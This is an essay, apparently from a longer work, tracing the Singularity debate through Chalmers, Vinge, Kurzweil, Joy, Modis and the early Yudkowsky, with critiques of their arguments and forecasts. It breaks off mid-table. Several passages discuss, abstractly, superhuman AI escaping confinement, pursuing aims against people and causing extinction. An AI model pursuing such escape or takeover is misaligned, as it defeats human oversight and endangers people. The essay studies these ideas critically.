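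David Chalmers thinks an intelligence explosion is most likely to fail because people or machines choose not to create successors. When he discussed this possibility with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, his term for AI more intelligent than humans, because a foreign power might then build it first. Good had taken a similar view of international competition in 1998.

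### The exchange in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*

The journal published 26 commentaries on the paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counted about fifteen that were favourable or at least sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that rejected the thesis outright.

Some critics attacked the first premise. Selmer Bringsjord argued that human minds can do things that no ordinary computer can, and that an ordinary computer could never create a system with such powers. Chalmers saw little reason to believe that humans have such powers. If they don't, the minds of mice and Einstein both fall within the range of ordinary computation, which leaves plenty of room for intelligence greater than Einstein's. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a problem with the argument from evolution. Intelligent beings can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence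 evolved, however rarely that happens, so our existence is poor evidence that it evolves easily. Chalmers found this serious enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rely mainly on the argument from brain simulation.

Other critics questioned the idea of intelligence itself. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise would be centred on humans. In a separate discussion described in *The Singularity, Again*, the philosopher Ned Block suggested that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers answered this kind of objection by saying that the argument needs only one ability that can amplify itself, such as programming, and other abilities that increase with it. He conceded that the second condition is far from trivial, since programming ability might explode without bringing much wisdom with it.

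Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years. That might amount to AI+, but it is much smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott made the most important objection, that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, since each new machine must exceed the last by at least δ. That makes the argument valid, but it does not show that anyone could build such a series of machines. Chalmers acknowledged that one can still question this premise and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis.

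He also argued that speed and numbers might be enough even if machines could not become much cleverer. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Such a being could perhaps do the project's thinking in a second, but not the work of building factories and producing uranium and plutonium. AI research has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its experiments also take time to run.

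Chalmers's reply includes a parody of Good that he heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher, trained to surpass all existing teachers, could train even better teachers, so there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The argument has the same form as Good's, yet people have been teaching teachers for thousands of years without such an explosion. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and human brains limit what any pupil can learn.

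AI design may escape those limits, but that is an assumption the argument requires. The argument therefore depends mostly on the proportionality thesis, and testing that thesis requires measuring how much an improvement in one AI system contributes to the next and how long the necessary experiments take.

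## Vernor Vinge and the limit of prediction, 1993

Vernor Vinge thought that Good had captured "the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to focus on his fiction (Popular Science, *Vernor Vinge, influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity,’ has died*). He wrote in the magazine Omni in January 1983 that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, after which the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". He made the full case in a symposium paper for NASA, which also circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993).

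### Four routes and a date

Vinge saw several ways for technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence, and he took this variety as a reason for confidence that one would work:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves would count as superhuman.
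- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved so steadily for decades that Vinge felt able to give a date. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That window has four years left. Machines already outdo people at some intellectual work, but the event as Vinge (2007) described it in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* requires creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

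The date also depended on a guess about the brain's computing power. At a Thinking Machines Corporation workshop in August 1992, participants disagreed about how far the largest computers fell short of it. A few put the gap at a factor of a thousand at most, while others suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the factor might be ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the hardware would match the brain in 2007 on the first estimate and in 2042 on the second. Most participants expected it to do so in ten to forty years. Vinge added that thinking machines would probably arrive some time after that, because developing the software would involve many false starts.

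### The comparison with the rise of humankind

Vinge expected a break in history because the arrival of human intelligence had already caused one. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can try out an action in their heads first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at still higher speeds would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals. Vinge thought that developments once expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within a century.

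In 1998 Robin Hanson organised a debate on these claims. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people he invited to comment, including Good. Thirteen of them commented, though Good did not, and Vinge answered each in turn.

Hanson himself objected that people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and further years of study add less. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design work had become harder too. He also argued that a one-off gain in intelligence should raise output once, without making it grow faster afterwards. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, expected a surge instead of a singularity, because even a very fast mind would have to wait for experiments and slower colleagues.

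Vinge replied that he still thought the change would be very fast, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. Vinge (2005) described a "hard takeoff" as a transition that might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake and said it was quite possibly beyond any rational planning. A soft takeoff would take years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended.

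### The world without a Singularity

In 1993 Vinge also described what people would see if the Singularity never came. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued that computers could not have minds, and the brain might be far more powerful than most people assumed. In that case, he wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further progress. People would own very powerful machines, but none would ever develop a mind, and progress would end in what seemed like a golden age.

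In later talks, Vinge gave software as the reason the Singularity might not happen. In 2005 he suggested a law under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under such a law, increasing hardware power from a thousand times its starting level to a million times would only double the software's effectiveness. In 2007 he described a scenario in which large software projects fail ever more spectacularly, demand for advanced chips dries up, and Moore's law ends without any physical barrier. By 2040 in this scenario, elderly nerds wander around old people's homes asking where the Singularity is.

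He did not think such a world would be safe. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), in his scenario "A Return to MADness" environmental stress drives nations back to nuclear confrontation, and after one "bad afternoon" humanity dwindles to extinction. In "The Golden Age", population settles at about three billion and people prosper for thousands of years. Vinge thought a third scenario, in which civilisation endlessly falls and recovers, was more plausible than the golden one. He recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance. He still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

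In 1998 Vinge said he would bet on failure if programmers went on specifying every step. If the most powerful systems began to look biological and somewhat unpredictable within ten or fifteen years, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way. Neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming step by step, took over much of AI research from about 2012. Vinge did well on this test, although the success of neural networks does not show how far they can go.

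### The argument from competition

Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

The argument resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Two rival countries can each build a better machine or hold back. A country that builds gains the lead if its rival holds back, and avoids falling behind if its rival builds. Both therefore build, although both might prefer that neither did. An agreement that they could verify and enforce would change this calculation, and Vinge did not explain why they could never reach one.

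The essay also contains a tension. Vinge insisted that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. A government that believed him would see little advantage in building one first. His argument works better for a series of small steps, each useful and apparently safe. He did expect the last step to surprise even the researchers, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters.

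Vinge argued that competition would also undermine built-in rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people. Rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so people would have a reason to build the more dangerous kind. He doubted that people could keep a superhuman mind confined.

In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined two states with rival military programmes, each convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently, and each taking bigger risks as the race neared its end. He thought this might cause human extinction. When Yudkowsky called the Singularity both good and practically unavoidable, Vinge admitted that he was drawn to the same view but was wary of it, noting that many successful ideologies had combined those two claims, whether or not they were true.

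Vinge wrote in 1993 that people could still influence how the Singularity started. He compared it to an avalanche, since small things set off even the largest ones, but added that it might not be clear which nudge was the right one.

### Extinction and worse

Vinge thought that most speculation about superhuman minds dealt only with "weak superhumanity", meaning a mind like ours that runs faster. At a million times human speed, such a mind would live through a thousand years in under nine hours. Strong superhumanity would be different in kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He believed that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, even though people can say less about it than about the weak kind.

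Vinge listed human extinction as one possible result but added that it "may not be the scariest possibility". He based a worse one on how people treat animals. A superhuman world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, such as running devices or serving as parts of larger minds. Some might only process signals. Others might be very human-like, but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person of our time in a mental hospital. None of them would have to be flesh and blood, yet they might be the closest thing left to people. Good had feared that humans would become redundant, but in Vinge's worse case something like a human mind stays useful.

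Vinge offered a "Meta-Golden Rule" as a possible source of kindness: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He remembered Good proposing the rule but could not find where Good had written it. He said most of his friends did not believe in it because it is so hard to say what the stronger party would gain.

### Making people more intelligent

Vinge put more hope in intelligence amplification (IA), which means using technology to make people more intelligent. In some sense, this happens whenever people get better access to information or to each other. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also thought IA might be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making the human mind.

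Vinge proposed projects to amplify human intelligence with computers, including portable ways to use a computer network and direct links to the brain, which would help stroke victims even at 100 bits a second. He also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers. The world champion Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and for some years such teams could beat computers playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. If other fields go the same way, amplification will keep people involved only for a time.

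Vinge had hoped to conclude that intelligence amplification (IA) was clearly safer than AI, but he could not. One reader of his draft warned that IA would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also argued that millions of years of evolution have led people to treat competition as deadly, and that a machine designed from scratch might be gentler. In 2005 he still favoured IA because it might let researchers keep up as events approached a runaway. He wanted governments to encourage public research, since he thought nobody could ban secret military research.

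### Whether the unknowable can be dangerous

Vinge had encountered the limit of prediction when writing fiction. One of his early stories was about a chimpanzee with human intelligence, and the obvious sequel was about the first amplified human. He tried to write something similar, but the editor John Campbell replied that he could not write this story and "Neither can anyone else" (quoted in Yudkowsky's *Vingean uncertainty*). An author can't give a character a cleverer plan than the author can think of.

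However, if nothing can be known about the world after the Singularity, much of Vinge's essay has no basis. Nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good outcome, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected in the 1998 debate. It would also make no more sense to call the event dangerous than to call it good.

Vinge ends the 1993 essay by suggesting that the new era is too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil. He argued that this frame assumes separate, unchanging minds with narrow channels of communication between them, while superhuman minds might copy and merge parts of themselves. Immortality would also be strange, because a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that did grow might lose all fellow feeling with the person it had been. Yet Vinge still relied on the frame of good and evil when he called the possible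 outcomes "pretty bad" and hoped that those who stayed human would be treated kindly.

Several participants in the debate thought that people could know quite a lot. Hanson denied that superhumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans can, and groups of humans manage systems that no single member understands. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that a prediction need not be certain, only better than treating all futures as equally likely. He added that physics rules some things out, such as signals faster than light. That limits how fast a machine could spread through space, but we can't infer from it whether the machine would spare anyone.

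Hal Finney, in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), took the comparison with insects seriously. Butterflies instinctively avoid large animals, including people, so they can predict some human behaviour, which is useful to them. But insects had no instinct to avoid pesticides, so this ability did not protect them from the main threat.

Vinge softened his claim, coming to think that a superhuman mind might have extraordinary intuition while the part that made its decisions was not much deeper than a person. Hanson mostly accepted that Vinge meant only "less understandable", not "unknowable". But he later wrote "O.K. Uncle" and complained that the concept now seemed to mean just that big changes would come with superhumans. The weaker claim avoids the paradox, because something can be hard to understand and still be plainly dangerous. But Vinge did not always keep to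 it, and in 2007 he said that events after the Singularity were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

Yudkowsky gives the same answer he gave about Deep Blue, whose victory spectators could predict without guessing its moves. He explains why in *Belief in Intelligence* with the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can be sure of arriving because he knows what the friend wants and trusts the friend to find the way.

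*Vingean uncertainty* develops the idea with a chess example. Suppose you estimate the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program picks its moves at random with those probabilities. You would have the same expectations about either player's next move, but you would still expect Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose. This is because a surprising move by Deep Blue is probably better than the one you had in mind, while a surprising move by the random player is probably a blunder.

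So we can predict that a superhuman machine with aims opposed to ours would probably get its way, even if we can't predict how. This prediction depends on knowing the machine's aims, however. The rules of chess define the aim of the game, but we don't know what a mind that nobody has built yet will want. Bostrom suggested that the makers would choose its values unless they made a serious mistake. If they do choose the values, forecasters could study the makers to predict them. Yudkowsky adds that we can draw some conclusions without knowing the final goal. Anyone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, whatever the power was for.

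It also takes less knowledge to call something dangerous than to call it good. A person has reason not to drink from an unlabelled bottle in a garage, because many liquids kept in garages are poisonous, but they would need to know what was in the bottle to recommend it. Vinge's comparison with animals gives a similar reason for caution, since humans have often harmed less capable species. It doesn't show how likely disaster is, and it can't support his hopes for a good outcome.

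### Farrell and the systems people already live in

The political scientist Henry Farrell, writing shortly after Vinge's death in March 2024, argued that people lived among systems they could not understand long before anyone worried about AI. He used the name "Vinge's Fork" for the choice between an AI that crushes civilisation and one that helps it spread through the cosmos, and he saw an older disagreement behind it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico held that people can understand what they have made, whereas Franz Kafka's characters struggle against human institutions too vast and irrational for anyone to understand, let alone defeat.

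Farrell thinks much of the AI debate repeats this disagreement. Rationalists expect superhuman machines to reason their way towards goals people can understand, while some of AI's keenest promoters celebrate forces nobody can understand or control. He thinks both pictures are misleading, because he does not expect AI to have a will of its own any time soon. People do not fully understand markets, bureaucracies or democracies either, but they moderate these systems and set them against one another to make room for their own lives.

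The statistician Cosma Shalizi, whom Hanson had invited to the 1998 debate, went further in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). He argued that the Singularity had already happened, as the Industrial Revolution, and was over by the end of 1918. In his account, it made long-range forecasts of technology impossible, transformed human life, and created vast information-processing systems indifferent to people. Damien Sullivan made a similar case in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, noting that reportedly no one person fully understood a Boeing 747.

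These examples count against the prediction horizon as a reason for alarm. People came through the Industrial Revolution though they could not foresee where it led, so human affairs can continue even when nobody understands the forces that shape them. But markets and bureaucracies usually change over years, and they consist of people, who can strike, vote or resign. Farrell's comparison therefore depends on his judgement that AI will not act on aims of its own. If a machine could do so without human staff, people would need something similarly powerful to oppose it, and they would have no time to build it in a takeoff of 100 hours.

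## Ray Kurzweil and accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil adopted Vinge's term but not his view that the future beyond the Singularity is unpredictable. Kurzweil, an American inventor who built the first reading machine for the blind, believes that technology has always followed the same kind of curve, and that by extending it anyone can predict roughly when the Singularity will come and what life will be like afterwards. He puts the date at 2045. He expects people to merge with superhuman machines and therefore not lose control of them.

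### The law

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) starts from the claim that evolution speeds up because each stage produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses. The first cells took billions of years to develop, while *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. Kurzweil argues that technology continues this process by improving tools instead of genes.

A single technology, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve, growing exponentially at first and then levelling off. When one paradigm nears its ceiling, engineers turn to another, which starts its own S-curve from a higher point, and the successive S-curves together produce exponential growth. His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculating machines that shows how much computing $1,000 would buy. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and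 integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the fifth. The amount of computing $1,000 would buy doubled every three years before 1950, every two years by the 1960s and every year by 2001.

A short model in the essay shows where the exponential comes from. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

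where a and b are constants. Together these give dW/dt = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth. But spending on computers has grown exponentially too, so he multiplies V in the second equation by spending, N = e^(kt). The growth rate of W is then ab·e^(kt), which itself grows exponentially. He calls this double exponential growth. (The solution he prints is wrong, since it reduces to an exponential of t², but his equations do give a double exponential.) Unlike hyperbolic growth, it stays finite at every date. Kurzweil accepts this and says that progress will only look infinite to people with today's brains.

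Kurzweil has narrowed the scope of the law over the years. In 2001 he applied it to "any true evolutionary process", including biology, with examples ranging from DNA sequencing to the growth of the internet. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) kept this scope and explained that as one paradigm levels off, pressure builds to find a replacement. By 2012 he was limiting the law to the capacity and price-performance of information technology. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, likewise describes information technology getting cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design.

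The narrow version is easier to defend, because a law of all evolution would have to explain why accidents such as asteroid impacts, which can shift later events by millions of years, do not disrupt its schedule. But the narrow version supports less of Kurzweil's account, since cheap computing does not by itself cure diseases.

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil also wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. That is one doubling about every 16 months. The double exponential formula he had fitted to twentieth-century machines implies an increase of more than 100,000 times over the same period. Computing kept getting exponentially cheaper, but the improvement did not speed up as he had predicted.

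### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known figure is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade. This gives his total if each decade counts at its final rate, so that the first contributes 10 × 2 = 20 years and the second 10 × 4 = 40. The last column of the table shows the total if the rate stops rising in 2050, at 32 times its 2000 level.

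| Decade | Rate (2000 = 1) | Years of progress | Running total | Total if the rate levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000s | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2010s | 4 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 2020s | 8 | 80 | 140 | 140 |
| 2030s | 16 | 160 | 300 | 300 |
| 2040s | 32 | 320 | 620 | 620 |
| 2050s | 64 | 640 | 1,260 | 940 |
| 2060s | 128 | 1,280 | 2,540 | 1,260 |
| 2070s | 256 | 2,560 | 5,100 | 1,580 |
| 2080s | 512 | 5,120 | 10,220 | 1,900 |
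| 2090s | 1,024 | 10,240 | 20,460 | 2,220 |

Half of Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress would come in the 2090s, and 97 per cent after 2050. If the rate of progress levels off at mid-century, the total drops to about a ninth of his figure. If the rate instead falls from then on as steadily as it rose, the total is 1,240 years. The figure also has little to do with his date for the Singularity, 2045, when the running total is only about 460 years.

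Progress has no standard unit, and Kurzweil measures it by the time between paradigm shifts, so the result depends on which events count as shifts. His *Reinventing humanity* equates the twentieth century with about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. His 2001 essay puts the figure at 25 years and predicts 100 years' worth at that rate by 2025. These figures imply that the first 25 years of this century brought four or five times as much progress as the twentieth century, which produced aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear weapons and computers, and few people would say that they did.

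### Six epochs

*The Singularity Is Near* divides the history of the universe into six epochs, according to where information is stored. In the first four, it is stored in atoms and molecules, then in DNA, then in brains, then in technology. In the fifth, which begins with the Singularity, human technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe and "wakes it up".

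Kurzweil's dates for the fifth epoch begin with hardware. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. He thought software was also needed and would come mainly from copying the brain's design. Nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, would scan that design from inside the brain's capillaries by about 2030. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes his forecast that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". By 2045, he says, people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI.

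Kurzweil expects humans and machines to merge gradually. Implants and nanobots would add machine intelligence to the brain, and because only the machine part would keep improving, most of a person's thinking would eventually happen there. Some people would refuse to merge, and Kurzweil thinks superhuman intelligences would need only a trivial part of their capacity to look after these people, who would see them as "transcendent servants".

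Kurzweil predicts that genetic technology would first slow or reverse ageing, and that nanobots would then end it by repairing the body and replacing its organs. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil confuses collecting biological data with understanding it. The cost of reading a genome has fallen exponentially, but knowledge of what genes do has grown much more slowly.

Critics have compared the sixth epoch to religious prophecy, but Kurzweil presents it as an inference from his law. The law implies that a civilisation with simple machines should need only a few centuries to start filling the universe with intelligence. Astronomers have found no sign of this, so he concludes that humans are probably alone. But astronomers would also find no sign of it if civilisations usually destroyed themselves first or if their technology levelled off, and levelling off would count against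 the law.

### Bill Joy's call to give up research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 and left with part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He was troubled by a passage in the book written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. The passage described a future in which either people depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide, or a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

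In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves. One engineered microbe or robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies might require only knowledge, so a few people could do damage on a scale that once took a state. Joy wanted people to relinquish the most dangerous fields of research.

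In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the dangers, and said he often defended him against people who thought such machines impossible, but disagreed about the remedy. He argued that nanotechnology results from miniaturisation throughout industry, so a government could not stop it by closing one project. The research that might produce a plague might also cure cancer. He also argued that any company or country that gave up technological progress would ruin itself economically, and that a broad ban would drive the work underground, leaving it to the least responsible people.

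He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Engineers would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, a machine would have to request the instructions for copying itself from a secure server, which could refuse. Regulation, police surveillance and technical defences would deal with other threats. Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, whose damage he put at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks.

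Computer viruses are a weak precedent because engineers learned to stop them through many attacks, and an engineered plague might not allow a second try. Kurzweil answered that people would guard against a lethal threat far more intensely. Joy's point about knowledge weakens both men's proposals. If the work requires no uranium or large factory, inspectors have little to look for, so a ban is hard to enforce. A professional guideline is no better, since a terrorist would not follow it.

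Kurzweil said less about superhuman AI. In 2005 he wrote that the best defence was to strengthen liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge, because machine intelligence would be part of society and reflect its values. This argument relies on humans merging with machines. But he expects machines to match people in 2029, and wrote in 2001 that a computer at that level "will necessarily soar past it". On his timetable, superhuman machines would therefore exist for some years before the merger, and he gives little reason to expect them to share human values.

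### Modis and the S-curve

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, disputed the exponential curve itself. He argued that natural growth never stays exponential for long and always turns out to follow an S-curve, as a rabbit population does in a fenced field. By the time the population reaches 13 per cent of its maximum size, an exponential curve that matches its early growth is 15 per cent too high, and the gap then widens quickly.

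Modis inferred that technologies that already seriously affect society can grow at most another fourteenfold. He reasoned that anything below about a tenth of its final size is too small to matter much, like a tree seedling that a rabbit can still eat. He supported this with figures for American oil production, computer chips and world population. But computers were already changing business and science in the 1970s, and they have improved far more than fourteenfold since.

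Kurzweil's reply appeared in the same volume, *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012). He complained that he had made the same point about S-curves himself, and that Modis's examples of growth that stopped, such as car accidents, AIDS cases and GDP, had nothing to do with information technology. That second objection was not quite fair, because Kurzweil's 2005 book includes a chart of American GDP growing exponentially. He also said that the number of transistors on a chip belongs to a single paradigm, and that the right measure is calculations per second per dollar. He estimated that physics allows that measure to improve by a further factor of trillions.

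Software had improved as well. Kurzweil cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

Modis had a better argument, that the stack of S-curves has a ceiling of its own. Suppose one paradigm improves computing a thousandfold before it levels off, the next a hundredfold, the next tenfold and the last threefold. Together they improve computing three-millionfold and then progress stops, so the stack is an S-curve too. It stays exponential only if each new paradigm brings as large a gain, in as short a time, as the one before. Computing has successfully changed paradigms four times. The limits of physics leave room for further improvement, but that does not mean engineers can keep up the pace.

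Modis's forecasts also show how hard it is to predict where growth will level off while it is still under way. He wrote that internet use had peaked at 72 per cent of Americans, would not rise much above 67 per cent in the European Union, and would reach a ceiling of 33 per cent in the rest of the world within ten years. By 2025 more than nine in ten Americans and EU residents were online, as were nearly three quarters of all people. He had expected a decade of slow growth in poorer countries before any second S-curve, but that slowdown never came. He also predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would grow at most another eightfold. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012 had about 3 billion, while Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, has 80 billion.

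Kurzweil and Modis disagreed about what the same data showed. Modis had collected 302 turning points in the history of the universe from fifteen lists and grouped them into 28 milestones, ending with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil used the data in his 2005 book to show acceleration. When Modis extended the trend exponentially from one milestone to the next, he got new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change within another year. An S-shaped trend put the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078.

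Some twenty years after his first forecast, Modis found in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the milestones predicted by the exponential curve had appeared, and he took this as confirmation of the S-curve. Someone else might count gene editing or large language models as milestones. Modis had suggested in 2012 that milestones might only seem to crowd together because people remember recent events better than distant ones.

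### The cost of keeping up the pace

Kurzweil's model assumes that better tools make the next improvement easier. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measured how much research each improvement took. It calculated research productivity by dividing a field's rate of growth by the number of researchers behind it, estimated from research spending and wages. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

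Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over those four decades, doubling about every ten years. In Kurzweil's model, growing resources speed up progress, which produces the double exponential. Bloom and his colleagues found that growing resources only kept progress from slowing down. Their result shows that exponential growth has depended on hiring ever more researchers, though not that it must end. When the number of researchers stops growing, progress should slow unless machines can take over enough of the research.

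### How the predictions have done

Kurzweil has built several ventures on his forecasts. He and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in California, which charged executives $15,000 for nine days of training in exponential technologies. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* pointed out that such ventures depend on his credibility. By his own count, 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were right, 89 of them entirely. By a later count, 127 of 147 predictions were right, or 86 per cent. Luu's *futurist predictions* noted that Diamandis and others have often repeated this figure.

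Independent assessors gave him much lower marks. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, broke the forecasts for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them in random order as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false, accepting anything that had come true by 2011. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, worked under looser conditions. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. The table shows each rating's share of the total in each audit.

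| Audit | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 forecasts, nine volunteers | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| 2009 forecasts, Youtopia | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 forecasts, 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 65% |

These scores do not reflect how difficult each prediction was. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would remain conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, and the two counted equally even though the first was bold and the second was safe. Many of the statements also depend on the same trends and tend to succeed or fail together. Nobody scored another forecaster of 1999 on the same questions, so it is hard to say whether 42 per cent is good, though it is clearly much less than Kurzweil claimed.

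One of Armstrong's readers observed that Kurzweil's forecasts about software did better than those about hardware and biology. His forecasts about virtual reality were particularly weak, as was his expectation that carbon nanotubes would replace silicon in chips by 2019. Some readers suggested that he gets the events right but the timing wrong. If everything takes twice as long as he said in 1999, his forecasts for 2029 will come true in 2059.

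Progress in AI has not been that slow. Kurzweil has long predicted that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people who exchange text messages with it can't tell it from a human. In an experiment published in 2025 by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and they picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor sets a harder test, in which each judge questions the machine for two hours.

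His stronger forecast, that AI will do everything any human can do by 2029, has not come true as of December 2026. AI systems solve famous problems in mathematics and write a great deal of software, but they still fail at many ordinary jobs, and robots cannot do the work of a plumber or a nurse. There is still a serious possibility that the forecast will come true on time, which few AI researchers would have said in 1999.

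If Kurzweil's date proves correct, the method he predicted will still have been largely wrong, because engineers built today's systems without nanobots or a detailed scan of the brain. But he did write in 2001 that computers would learn by reading "all of the world's literature", which is close to how language models are trained.

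## Eliezer Yudkowsky and the rationalist community

Eliezer Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the Singularity, which Kurzweil expected to arrive roughly on schedule whatever any one person did. Yudkowsky now campaigns for a worldwide halt to the research that might produce it. He first argued for the Singularity among the Extropians, a group of transhumanists named after "extropy", their term for the opposite of entropy. Max More had helped to start their magazine in 1988. In the 1990s, people who took nanotechnology, cryonics and machine minds seriously met on their mailing list, including Robin Hanson, Hal Finney, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

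### The sum of 1996

On 16 November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky (1996) argued to the list that computer power would go to infinity four years after machines matched human researchers. Computer power doubles every two years, he reasoned, and once machines do the research, it will double every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the machines experience them. After the first doubling, the machines think twice as fast and get through two subjective years in one calendar year. The doublings therefore take 2 years, then 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, which adds up to 4 years.

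Yudkowsky was answering Hanson, who had pointed out that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky thought that speed alone would overcome any such difficulty. The next day Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had yet to show why it should double every two subjective years.

A small change to the calculation shows how much it depends on that last assumption. Suppose that building factories and testing chips takes up six months of the original two years, and that faster thinking does not shorten this work.

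| Doubling | Years it takes, thinking only | Total years | Years it takes, with six months of fixed work | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 | 3 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
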